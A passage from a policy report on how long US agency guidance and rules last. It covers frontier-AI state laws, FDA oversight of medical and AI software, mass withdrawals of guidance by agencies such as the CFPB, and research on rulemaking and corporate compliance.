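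California's act also lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal law, rule or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The June framework is very unlikely to qualify, because its text is secret and the companies briefed on it found no public reporting process.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The preemption requested by the White House could override both states' laws, because its plan is aimed most directly at state regulation of frontier AI development.

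Brookings expected soft law to guide a technology first and then shape binding law once it had been shown to work. California roughly followed this path, although the state drew more on companies' existing practices than on federal agency guidance. Its move to binding law is unusual internationally. Schwab and colleagues found that in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, only 22 percent of provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

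### AI instruments and what became of them

Years in use run to December 2026 for instruments still in force.

| Instrument | Date | Fate | Years in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-21-06 | November 2020 | Dormant; five of 41 agencies published the plans it called for | Almost none in practice |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Withdrawn in effect; gone from the White House website in January 2025 | Over 2 |
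| EEOC document on disability and hiring software | May 2022 | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Under 3 |
| EEOC document on Title VII and hiring software | May 2023 | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Under 2 |
| CFPB circular on complex algorithms | May 2022 | Withdrawn in May 2025; Regulation B still requires reasons | 3 |
| CFPB circular on sample forms | September 2023 | Withdrawn in May 2025; Regulation B still requires reasons | Under 2 |
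| Executive order on AI (Biden) | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Over 1 |
| OMB memo M-24-10 | March 2024 | Replaced by M-25-21, which kept most of it | 1 |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | April 2025 | In force | Over 1 |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | December 2025 | In force | 1 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | In force, with a revision pending; a model for legal defences in state law | Almost 4 |
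| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | In force; part of a legal defence in Texas | Over 2 |
| Federal Reserve guidance SR 11-7 | April 2011 | Replaced by SR 26-2 in April 2026 | 15 |
| Voluntary framework for covered models | July 2026 | In force, but unpublished | Under 1 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force as binding state law since January 2026 | Almost 1 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |

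## Medical software: guidance backed by premarket review

The Federal Reserve's guidance on bank models lasted 15 years, backed by regular examinations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stronger power, because companies can't sell many medical devices, including software, until the agency clears or approves them. If guidance lasts longer when an agency has that kind of power, FDA guidance should outlive NHTSA's. For 35 years, the FDA has maintained its guidance on getting software through review. But it has changed its position more than once on which software needs review at all, and its binding rule on a similar question for laboratory tests lasted less than a year.

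### How premarket review works

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, the least risky, go on sale without review. Makers of most Class II devices file a 510(k) notification to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has excluded it.

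FDA guidance does not bind companies, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law. But the maker has to persuade a reviewer who works from the guidance, and a disagreement can delay the launch. Following the guidance also does not guarantee success, as e-cigarette makers found in Wages and White Lion.

### The draft policy of 1987 and 1989

The FDA first wrote a software policy after accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients in the United States and Canada overdoses of up to 100 times the prescribed dose. Its manufacturer had removed the hardware safeguards of earlier models and relied on software instead. The machine had reached the American market through a 510(k) premarket review that did not catch the problem.

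In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on software, which it revised in 1989. The policy aimed to apply the least control that would keep patients safe. Decision-support programs would be exempt if they left time for "competent human intervention", meaning that a doctor or nurse could check the output before it affected the patient. The FDA worried more about a program that prompted a nurse to inject a dose immediately than about one that recommended a schedule well in advance.

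The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in January 2005. CDC's *FDA Draft Guidance for Mobile Medical Devices* reproduces the FDA's later explanation that software had become too varied and complex for a single policy. *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, an article by the law firm Fish & Richardson, calls the withdrawal unusual and says it left industry "somewhat in the dark". Lawyers went on advising clients from the 1989 text because they had nothing else as concrete.

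This history is behind Cortez's warning that temporary guidance can become a "long-term crutch". The neglect is clear, but there is less evidence that a disaster will end it. The Therac-25 accidents led only to a draft. Between 2009 and 2011 the New York Times documented hundreds of radiation errors that involved software and its users, including 621 mistakes in New York State alone from 2001 to 2008. The FDA investigated but did not write a general rule on software. Its binding 2011 rule covered only low-risk programs that store, transfer, convert or display data from devices.

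During the same years the FDA kept its instructions for reviewers up to date. FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996) announced a draft to replace reviewer guidance from 1991. The agency issued final versions in 1998, 2005 and 2023. Its staff needed this document whenever a company submitted a device containing software, but they did not need the 1989 policy for their daily work.

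### Mobile apps and the 2016 statute

The FDA returned to the general question when medical apps appeared on phones. In guidance drafted in 2011 and finalized in September 2013, it sorted apps into three groups. It would regulate apps that turned a phone into a medical device or worked as an accessory to one, such as an app that reads a blood glucose meter. It would use enforcement discretion for apps that met the legal definition of a device but posed little risk. The rest, such as electronic textbooks, were not devices. The agency also reassured phone makers and app stores that it would generally regulate only the app's developer.

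The FDA revised this guidance in 2015, 2019 and 2022 but kept its basic approach, so the guidance has lasted 13 years. Premarket review may have helped it last, since developers wanted to know whether their products needed review. But the guidance was also lenient, and by Mendelson's argument it would be expected to last a long time with or without a review requirement.

Congress wrote part of this leniency into law. In December 2016, section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* lists them as administrative software, software that supports a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, medical device data systems, and some decision support for clinicians. The FDA already left much of this software alone, but a new commissioner could have changed that. The agency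 would now need a new statute to regulate administrative or lifestyle software as a device. It can still regulate a patient-record, data-system or decision-support function, but only if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely and names the function in a final order after public comment. The statute also superseded the FDA's 2011 rule on data systems, less than six years after the agency adopted it.

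### Four versions of the decision-support guidance

The exclusion for decision support has four criteria. The hardest to apply requires the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software. This closely resembles the "competent human intervention" of the 1987 draft. That draft had no legal force, and the FDA had withdrawn it 11 years before Congress acted.

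The FDA has interpreted the same statutory text four times. Its first draft came out in December 2017. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency would keep overseeing software that diagnoses meningitis from a spinal fluid test (RAPS, 2017). After criticism, the FDA published a second draft in September 2019. The law firm WSGR called this atypical, because the agency almost always finalizes guidance after one draft, and said the new version took a lighter regulatory approach. In it, the FDA proposed not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software.

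The FDA dropped that proposal in its final guidance of September 2022, under President Biden, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA to regulate more AI software tools as devices, guidance indicates*. The guidance also treated software as a device if the software gave a single recommendation or a patient's risk score for a disease. RAPS reports that Gottlieb, who had left office by then, argued that this could keep AI tools out of electronic medical records. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute.

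The FDA replaced the 2022 text on 6 January 2026, under President Trump. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post on a food and drug law blog, compares the two versions. Software may now offer a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, a developer can sell, without review, a program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but would need authorization if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

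The FDA made these changes through enforcement discretion and did not say that such software falls outside the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this lets the agency change its mind later. A developer that skips review in 2026 could therefore need a 510(k) after the next election for a product already in hospitals. The 2022 version lasted just over three years, which is short for a company that sells to hospitals.

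On the same day, the FDA loosened its guidance on general wellness products. In July 2025 it had warned the wearables company WHOOP that a feature estimating blood pressure made its product a medical device. The new guidance lets a non-invasive wearable estimate blood pressure without review if the company presents this only as a wellness feature and meets several other conditions. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to its *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*.

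### Whether the FDA's own procedure slows reversal

The FDA is unusual in having a binding regulation, 21 CFR 10.115, on how it makes guidance. Congress ordered the agency in 1997 to write one, and it did so in 2000. "Level 1" guidance covers first interpretations of a law, changes of policy that are more than minor, and complex or highly controversial subjects. FDA's *Withdrawal of Draft Guidance Documents Published Before December 31, 2013* (2015) explains that the agency must generally publish a draft of Level 1 guidance and take comments before finalizing it. For less important "Level 2" documents, it can take comments afterwards. Staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

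The procedure slows the FDA much more in issuing guidance than in reversing it. The FDA took almost five years and two drafts to finish its decision-support guidance in 2022, then replaced it in 2026 without asking for comments first. The regulation allows this when prior consultation is "not feasible or appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger found the lack of prior comment unusual because the changes were more than minor. The public can comment on the new text at any time (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026), but the FDA has no duty to respond.

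The FDA had used the exception before. In December 2016 it announced in immediately effective guidance that it would stop enforcing some conditions on the sale of hearing aids. The guidance lasted almost six years, until a binding rule on over-the-counter hearing aids took effect in October 2022. The rule, issued under a different president, codified the policy of easier sales.

Withdrawing guidance takes even less effort than revising it. In May 2015 the FDA withdrew 47 drafts in one notice, the oldest from 1988, and invited comments afterwards. The agency said it had not finished most of them because of higher priorities and a lack of resources, and that some had become outdated. A demanding procedure can therefore leave companies for decades with a draft that is officially not in effect but may be the only sign of what the agency thinks.

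### Pre-approved changes to AI devices

A maker that significantly changes a device generally needs a new clearance, which works poorly for software that developers keep retraining. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on approving some changes in advance. The maker would list the changes it expected, describe how it would test each one, and assess the risks. If the FDA authorized this plan along with the device, the maker could make the changes without another submission.

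Congress wrote the idea into the device statute in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The policy has continued through two changes of president, probably because the companies wanted it and Congress had confirmed the FDA's authority. An authorized plan becomes part of the device's own authorization, so the company would keep it even if the FDA withdrew the guidance.

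The FDA had no such statute for a related experiment, a pilot programme to certify software companies instead of individual products. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* explains that certified companies would face lighter review or none, and could make minor changes to AI devices without a submission each time. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it needed new powers to run it. GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) found that FDA officials still wanted updated powers over AI devices but had not told Congress which legal changes they needed.

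On 7 January 2025, two weeks before President Trump's inauguration, the FDA published a broader draft on AI-enabled devices. It covers what makers should submit about their data, testing and monitoring over a product's life. The FDA had not finalized the draft by the end of 2025, but it does not appear among the device documents that the agency had withdrawn by March 2026. Like the 1989 policy, it gives developers an idea of what reviewers may ask for, but the FDA has not committed to following it.

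### The laboratory test rule

Many laboratories design and run their own tests, some of which use algorithms to combine several measurements into one score. The FDA has long maintained that these tests are devices, but it generally chose not to enforce the device requirements against them after Congress passed the modern device law in 1976.

The agency tried to end this policy through guidance. It published a draft on the algorithm-based tests in 2007 and a plan for phasing in enforcement in 2014, but finalized neither. In 2020 the Trump administration's health department announced that the FDA could not require review of these tests without notice and comment. The Biden administration dropped that position in 2021, but the FDA used notice and comment anyway. Its final rule of 6 May 2024 would have phased out most of the enforcement discretion over four years. The FDA withdrew the old drafts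 the same day.

Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that the tests are professional services, which the device statute does not cover, and, relying on Loper Bright, gave the FDA's reading no deference. The government did not appeal. In September 2025 the FDA restored the old regulation and withdrew its compliance guide. Laboratories never had to comply, because the rule's first phase was not due to begin until May 2025.

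The informal policy lasted 48 years before the FDA tried to replace it with a binding rule, which lasted under 11 months. As with the FCC's 2010 internet rules, codifying the policy led a court to review a doubtful claim of authority, and the FDA ended up with less power than it had previously claimed.

### Medical software instruments and what became of them

Years in use run to December 2026 for instruments still in force. The laboratory test policy and rule appear for comparison.

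| Instrument | Date | Fate | Years in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft software policy | 1987, revised 1989 | Never final; withdrawn in January 2005 | 17, as a draft |
| Guidance on software in premarket submissions | 1991 | Replaced in 1998, 2005 and 2023; latest version in force | 35, as a series |
| Guidance on software validation | 2002 | In force, with one section replaced in 2025 | Almost 25 |
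| Mobile apps guidance | September 2013 | In force, after three revisions | 13 |
| Section 3060 exclusions | December 2016 | In force as binding law | 10 |
| Guidance on clinical evaluation of software | December 2017 | Withdrawn in January 2026 | 8 |
| Decision-support guidance, first final text | September 2022 | Replaced in January 2026 | Over 3 |
| Decision-support guidance, revised text | January 2026 | In force | Under 1 |
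| Guidance on pre-approved AI changes | December 2024 | In force; reissued in August 2025 | 2 |
| Draft on AI-enabled devices | January 2025 | Unfinished at the end of 2025 | None |
| Non-enforcement for laboratory tests | From 1976 | Continued after the court ruling | 50 |
| Laboratory test rule | May 2024 | Struck down in March 2025 | Under 1 |

### Does an approval step make guidance last?

The best evidence that guidance backed by premarket review lasts comes from the FDA's guidance on how to pass review or meet its quality rules. The agency has kept its advice on software submissions current since 1991. It has also kept most of its 2002 guidance on software validation. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, which the agency drafted in 2022 and finished in 2025 under a new administration, replaced only the section on manufacturers' own production and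 quality software. The FDA's guidance on designing devices lasted from 1997 until February 2026, when a new quality regulation replaced the one that the guidance explained.

Guidance can last for decades without an approval step, so age alone doesn't show that approval makes guidance last. In March 2026 the FDA also withdrew a 1977 guide to testing microwave ovens, which had lasted 48 years. Oven makers certify for themselves that they meet the FDA's radiation standard, much as carmakers do with NHTSA's standards. An approval step seems to help keep guidance current. Reviewers and applicants notice when a submission guide is out of date and have a reason to get it fixed.

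The hypothesis fails for guidance on which products need review. Review takes time and money, so companies lobby over which products need it, and a new administration can please them by exempting more products. That is roughly what happened with decision support software between 2022 and 2026. In these cases the review requirement probably made the guidance less stable, because it gave companies more reason to seek changes.

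The review requirement can also change. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department proposed to exempt 83 types of Class II device and one unclassified device from 510(k) review, including some AI products. MedTech Dive reports that many developers objected. Pear Therapeutics, which sold software for treating addiction, said the plan "endangers public health", and radiology societies also opposed it. The Biden administration dropped the plan. Companies that already had clearance had a commercial reason to want their competitors to need it too, and that interest may protect an approval requirement better than anything the agency writes about it.

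## Counts of guidance issued and withdrawn across agencies

Histories of particular technologies tend to cover guidance that was important or controversial enough to write about. Counts across agencies avoid some of that selection. Researchers have used them to study how much guidance agencies issue, whether agencies use it to get around rulemaking, and how much of it a new administration changes. The counts give only indirect evidence of how long guidance lasts, because none of them tracks documents from issue to withdrawal.

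### Whether agencies use guidance to get around rulemaking

In 2000 the law professor Todd Rakoff observed that agencies seemed to be using guidance more often in place of rules. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, others then speculated that agencies were avoiding the burden of rulemaking. Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, tested that explanation with two datasets.

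The first covered all the guidance and binding rules that five agencies issued from 1996 to 2006: the EPA, the FDA, the FCC, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Raso reasoned that leaders who wanted to avoid rulemaking would issue relatively more guidance when they were short of time or under pressure from Congress or the courts. The data did not show this:

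- Agencies issued 3.5 guidance documents for each binding rule in a president's first year and 11.4 in the third, but only 2.3 in the eighth, when their leaders had the least time left.
- The ratio was 9.4 when different parties held the presidency and Congress and 7.0 when one party held both. The difference was not statistically significant.
- Agencies that faced more congressional hearings or more appeals-court cases issued slightly less guidance relative to rules, with correlations of -0.22 and -0.24.

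This is fairly weak evidence. The data for the seventh and eighth years come from one presidency, Bill Clinton's, and a hearing may be a response to a controversial rule instead of a cause of guidance. Raso found no sign of a general rush to issue guidance at the end of an administration, though officials sometimes do this, as DOT did with its Comprehensive Plan for automated vehicles in January 2021.

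The second dataset came from a 2007 order by President George W. Bush that required agencies to list their "significant" guidance. A document counted as significant if, for example, it was likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or raised novel policy issues. In August 2008 the agencies listed 723 significant guidance documents. They had issued 9,338 significant binding rules since 1993, about 13 times as many.

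Agencies decided which guidance was significant, although OMB could review their choices. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, listed only two documents. The lists also left out independent agencies such as the FCC, and Raso could not get data for the FDA or for FMCSA, the trucking regulator. The total is therefore probably too low and omits some of the agencies that rely most on guidance.

The total number of guidance documents, significant or not, is far larger. Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against the use of guidance to impose new duties, counted more than 73,000 federal documents in the fall of 2020 and almost 110,000 in the summer of 2022. It links the 46 percent rise to President Biden's decision to lift his predecessor's limits on guidance. Some of the rise may instead have come from agencies putting older documents online.

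### How much guidance a new administration revised

Raso also used the 2008 lists to measure how much guidance the Bush administration had changed since succeeding the Clinton administration. Agencies had modified 103 of the 723 documents. Raso gives the share as 11.8 percent, but the agency figures work out to about 14 percent. DOT made 69 of the changes, and nearly all the FAA's were technical updates to aircraft safety standards. The other agencies revised 34 of 599 documents, or under 6 percent. The EPA revised only 4 of 204, and left unchanged several Clinton-era guidelines on assessing environmental risk that the new appointees might have been expected to dislike.

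These figures support the idea that old guidance survives mainly because leaving it in place takes no effort. But the method leaves out documents that Bush appointees withdrew before August 2008, because these no longer appeared on any list. An agency that had cancelled half its old guidance and revised none of the rest would have had a revision rate of zero.

The measured rate is also too low because the 723 documents include many that the Bush administration wrote itself, such as most of those from the Department of Homeland Security, which did not exist before 2002. Bush appointees had little reason to revise their own work, so the rate for inherited guidance was probably higher than 14 percent.

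In 2002 OMB asked the public to nominate guidance documents for reform and received 49 nominations. Four years later agencies had reformed 17, declined to change 21 and left 11 pending. Raso takes the small number of nominations and the slow response as signs that guidance was a low priority. The 35 percent reform rate was still well above the general revision rate. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if new appointees mostly act on documents that someone has asked them to change.

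### Whether rulemaking has really slowed

The usual explanation for heavy use of guidance is that court review and procedural requirements have made rulemaking too slow, which legal scholars call the ossification thesis. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested this thesis with data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that agencies could issue a sizeable number of rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed up some rules, although the effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time.

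Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined the volume and speed of Department of the Interior rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. An earlier study also found little support for one suspected cause of delay, White House review. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between that review and the time a rule took.

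Law professor Richard Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply from the GW Regulatory Studies Center. He argued that a count of days means little without a standard for how long is too long, and proposed using the judgement of people who know the agencies' work. Many of them think the delays cause serious problems.

Part of the disagreement is about which rules to count. An average over all rules includes many routine ones, whereas GAO's four-year average came from a few case studies. The starting date matters too. The 2010 study timed rules from proposal to completion, so it left out the years an agency spends before proposing anything. NHTSA's 2020 project on the safety of automated driving never reached a proposal, so a study that began with proposals would leave it out entirely.

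Yackee and Yackee are probably right that agencies can produce ordinary rules at a reasonable pace. For a new technology, it matters more how often agencies give up before proposing a rule, and neither study measured that.

### How many AI programmes have any means of enforcement

The largest count of soft law on AI is an Arizona State University database, which Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. It contains 634 programmes published worldwide from 2001 to 2019. About 90 percent date from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36 percent of the 634.

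About 30 percent of the programmes in this worldwide review, which the Carnegie Council article drew on, publicly mentioned some mechanism for enforcement or implementation. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, these mechanisms include staff training, internal committees and the appointment of a "champion" for the issue, as well as checks by outside parties. The share of programmes that anyone outside the organisation could enforce must therefore be smaller.

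The figure is low partly because of the types of programme counted. More than half were recommendations or strategies, and another quarter were statements of principle. Only 16 of the 634 were certification or voluntary programmes, which usually need some way to check that members comply.

The database has little information specifically about federal agency guidance. Government acting alone created 24 percent of the American programmes, and companies acting alone created 23 percent. Coverage stops at the end of 2019, before OMB's first memo on regulating AI and before NIST's framework. Because the database records what organisations published, it doesn't show how many of the 634 programmes are still in use.

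### Mass withdrawals

In a notice of 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its two circulars on algorithms in lending. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) breaks them down into 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 others, such as circulars and bulletins.

Party only partly explains which documents the CFPB withdrew. Cooley's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking* (2025) reports that more than 40 of them came from Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director under President Biden. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) notes that others dated back to 2011 and some came from President Trump's first term.

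The bureau withdrew the documents mainly because its new policy was generally not to issue guidance. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the documents' analysis or conclusions. The bureau had begun a review in April and, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". A lender that had built its procedures around one of the documents could not tell whether it would be reinstated.

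Other agencies have also cancelled guidance in bulk, usually in smaller numbers. The Justice Department withdrew 11 documents on disability access in March 2025, several of them about the pandemic. During the first Trump administration, the Education Department withdrew 72 documents on special education and rehabilitation in October 2017, and the Justice Department cancelled 25 on various subjects that December. Mass withdrawals can also happen without a change of president, as when the FDA withdrew 47 drafts in 2015.

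These totals don't show what share of its guidance each agency withdrew, because agencies seldom announce how many documents they are keeping. The bureau's 67 withdrawals would be most of its guidance if it had 80 documents in force, but less than a tenth if it had 800.

### Guidance cancelled by Congress

Congress can also cancel guidance under the Congressional Review Act. The Act uses the APA's broad definition of a rule, so it covers many interpretive rules and policy statements that never went through notice and comment. Agencies have often failed to submit such documents to Congress, so Congress can still vote to cancel them years later.

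Congress first used the Congressional Review Act to cancel guidance in 2018. The guidance was a March 2013 bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which explained how lenders that buy loans from car dealers could be liable for discrimination in the dealers' pricing. In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the bulletin was a rule under the act, which opened the period for a fast-track vote. President Trump signed the resolution cancelling the bulletin in May 2018, five years after the bureau issued it. In June 2025 Congress used the act to cancel a bank regulator's 2024 rule on mergers, along with a policy statement attached to the rule.

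Congress cancels guidance less often than agencies withdraw it, but its cancellations are harder to undo. An agency can reissue withdrawn guidance at any time, as the CFPB has suggested it might. Once Congress has canceled guidance under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not issue anything "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it.

### The rules about guidance

Presidents have also repeatedly changed the procedures for issuing guidance. President Obama revoked Bush's 2007 order within two weeks of taking office, but kept the OMB bulletin that accompanied it. In October 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13891, which required agencies to put any guidance they wanted to keep in effect in a public database and to allow at least 30 days of comment on significant guidance. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, and President Trump revoked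 Biden's order on the first day of his second term. It is unclear whether that restored the 2019 order, although America's Credit Unions described the CFPB's withdrawals as consistent with it.

The Department of Transportation had written similar requirements into the Code of Federal Regulations in a December 2019 rule. It rescinded them on 2 April 2021, arguing that many were already in its internal procedures and that they could slow important regulatory work. The department's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) restored and expanded them, effective 27 May 2026. The department now expects any delay to be minimal and to be offset by better documents. Most of the 18 comments on the proposal were supportive.

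The restored rule will affect NHTSA's successor to its 2017 vehicle guidance, because it applies to documents issued after it took effect:

- Lawyers must review all guidance. Significant documents also need the Secretary's approval and go to OMB.
- A document must carry a prominent statement that it does not bind the public, and must avoid words such as "must" unless it is describing an existing legal requirement.
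- The agency must estimate in good faith what the guidance will cost companies that choose to follow it.
- Significant guidance normally needs at least 30 days of public comment, and anyone may petition the department to change or withdraw a document.

The rule also lets companies petition DOT's General Counsel if they believe department staff broke the rule's enforcement procedures, which include a section on the use of guidance in enforcement cases. The General Counsel may decline to consider the petition, and DOT dropped a proposed right of appeal to the Secretary.

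The rule also slows expensive binding rules. DOT must normally publish an advance or supplemental notice for any rule costing $100 million a year or more, and may have to hold a formal hearing. That could give an agency a new reason to prefer guidance, despite the extra steps it requires.

| Instrument | Date | Fate | Years in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation on issuing guidance | September 2000 | In force | 26 |
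| Executive Order 13422 | January 2007 | Revoked in January 2009 | 2 |
| OMB bulletin on good guidance practices | January 2007 | In force | Almost 20 |
| Executive Order 13891 | October 2019 | Revoked in January 2021 | Over 1 |
| DOT procedural rule | December 2019 | Rescinded in April 2021 | Over 1 |
| Executive Order 13992, which revoked 13891 | January 2021 | Revoked in January 2025 | 4 |
| DOT procedural rule, restored | April 2026 | In force | Under 1 |

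DOT's first rule lasted about as long as the executive order behind it, even though it was in the Code of Federal Regulations. Rules about an agency's own procedure are exempt from notice and comment, so they are much easier to repeal than rules that bind companies. The FDA's regulation has probably lasted because Congress required it. The OMB bulletin is itself guidance, addressed to agencies, and has outlasted every order on the subject issued since 2007. It requires less than the orders did, so new administrations have had less reason to remove it.

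### How often binding rules fall

Agencies revise binding rules fairly often. Using GAO data, Raso calculated the number of rules each agency revised in 2007 as a percentage of the number it had issued in the previous eleven years: 29 percent at the Labor Department, 12 percent at the EPA, 9 percent at DOT and 1 percent at the FCC. Raso concluded that agencies modify guidance less often than rules. The percentages are rough because some of the revised rules were more than eleven years old. A revision may also be a small correction, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agencies repeal rules outright.

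Repealing a rule takes longer than withdrawing guidance. NHTSA needed more than a year just to remove obsolete text from its standards, while the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice. An agency that hurries a repeal also risks losing in court, as NHTSA did in *State Farm*.

Courts are probably a bigger threat to new rules than later administrations are. Raso cites a 1995 estimate by Pierce that courts invalidated rules in more than half of the cases challenging them. The figure is old and covers only challenged rules. Most rules never reach a court, so a typical rule is much less likely to be struck down. The estimate may be more accurate for disputed rules on new technologies, such as the FCC's 2010 internet rules or the FDA's laboratory test rule.

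Congress cancels very few rules. It used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 20 from 1996 to 2024, counting the auto-lending bulletin, while agencies issued 3,718 rules in 2006 alone. It cancelled 16 more in the first half of 2025, a sharp increase but still a tiny share of all rules. All but a few of those 16 had come out late in the previous president's term.

### What a survival study would need

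Nobody appears to have published a survival study of agency guidance, and Raso's work is the closest substitute. A survival study would track every document that a group of agencies issued in certain years and record when each one was replaced, withdrawn or codified. Documents still in force would count as having lasted at least until the study ended. With enough documents, a researcher could estimate how much a change of party in power shortens a document's life, and whether lenient guidance lasts longer than strict guidance.

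Lists of guidance in force can't substitute for counts of guidance issued and withdrawn, because they overrepresent documents that last. Suppose an agency issues ten documents a year, of which five last indefinitely and five are withdrawn after two years. After 20 years, its list would have 110 documents, 100 of them the lasting kind. A reader of the list would conclude that about nine in ten documents last, although half of those issued are withdrawn after two years.

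Such lists also count dormant guidance as surviving. OMB's memo M-21-06 would count as having survived its first change of president, although few agencies published the plans it called for. To tell dormant documents from active ones, a researcher would have to check whether later decisions cite them, agencies update them, or staff still answer questions about them. For a short time, the 2019 order's database requirement forced agencies to decide which documents they still supported.

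A count of withdrawals can overstate what was lost. The CFPB's circulars on algorithms count as two withdrawals, although lenders must still explain why they refuse credit. OMB's 2024 memo on government AI counts as another, although most of its requirements carried over to its replacement. To measure what companies lost, a study would have to compare the withdrawn guidance with the requirements that remained and find out whether anyone had changed their conduct because of it.

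DOT's restored rule may eventually make it easier to count the guidance that department issues and withdraws. Each new document must have a date and a unique identifier and state whether it revises or replaces an earlier one, and each agency must keep its current guidance in a searchable database. The content requirements apply only to guidance issued since May 2026, so they won't produce useful data until after at least one change of administration. The next administration could repeal the rule before then.

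## How companies responded to guidance

The broadest evidence on whether companies follow guidance comes from Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor who interviewed 135 people for a 2017 report to ACUS and a 2019 article. He found that some companies feel they have no real choice but to follow guidance, while others barely look at it. The difference depends mostly on what else the agency can do to a company and how often the two deal with each other. By that reasoning, NHTSA's advice on self-driving cars should have had only a modest effect, and what developers did after 2017 mostly fits that prediction.

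### Who took part in the interviews

The interviews ran from September 2016 to July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter of the interviewees were career agency officials, 48 percent worked in industry and 19 percent came from unions and advocacy groups. Of the 100 people who did not work for an agency at the time, 58 had previously. Nearly half of all the interviewees were experts on the EPA or the FDA. The others knew about workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health programmes or banking, and the eight areas did not include vehicle safety.

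Parrillo started with well-connected people at ACUS and asked each one to name others who knew about guidance. This is a sensible way to study a practice that leaves few written records, but it probably tilted the sample towards people who take guidance seriously, since interviewees were unlikely to name a small factory owner who had never read an agency's website. The interviews also record what people believed companies did, and don't measure how many companies did it.

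### Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

Approval requirements like the FDA's put the strongest pressure on companies to follow guidance. A company that needs a valuable permit or payment, and faces a slow and uncertain decision from the agency, will usually do whatever the agency seems to want.

Regular inspection has a similar effect. Where the law is complex, frequently inspected companies expect inspectors to find a violation eventually, so they follow guidance to build up goodwill beforehand. Federal inspectors visit each mine four times a year, and a former official told Parrillo that mine operators know their inspectors personally and receive guidance "all the time".

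Companies also face internal pressure to follow guidance. Many now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the agency. Parrillo notes that a company is "a 'they,' not an 'it'", so people who would like to ignore a guidance document may have to persuade colleagues who want to follow it.

The threat of punishment matters too, but its strength varies between industries. It depends on the chance that the agency will notice, the cost of fighting a case, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. The threat is strongest in health care, where the government can exclude a provider from Medicare and other federal programmes. Exclusion closed several hospitals between 2001 and 2013, so few providers dare to contest an accusation. A former Medicare official said that failing to follow clear guidance would put "a huge bullseye on your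 back". Fines on large companies seem to matter less. Drug makers have paid billions of dollars in settlements, but these were often a manageable share of the revenue from the product concerned.

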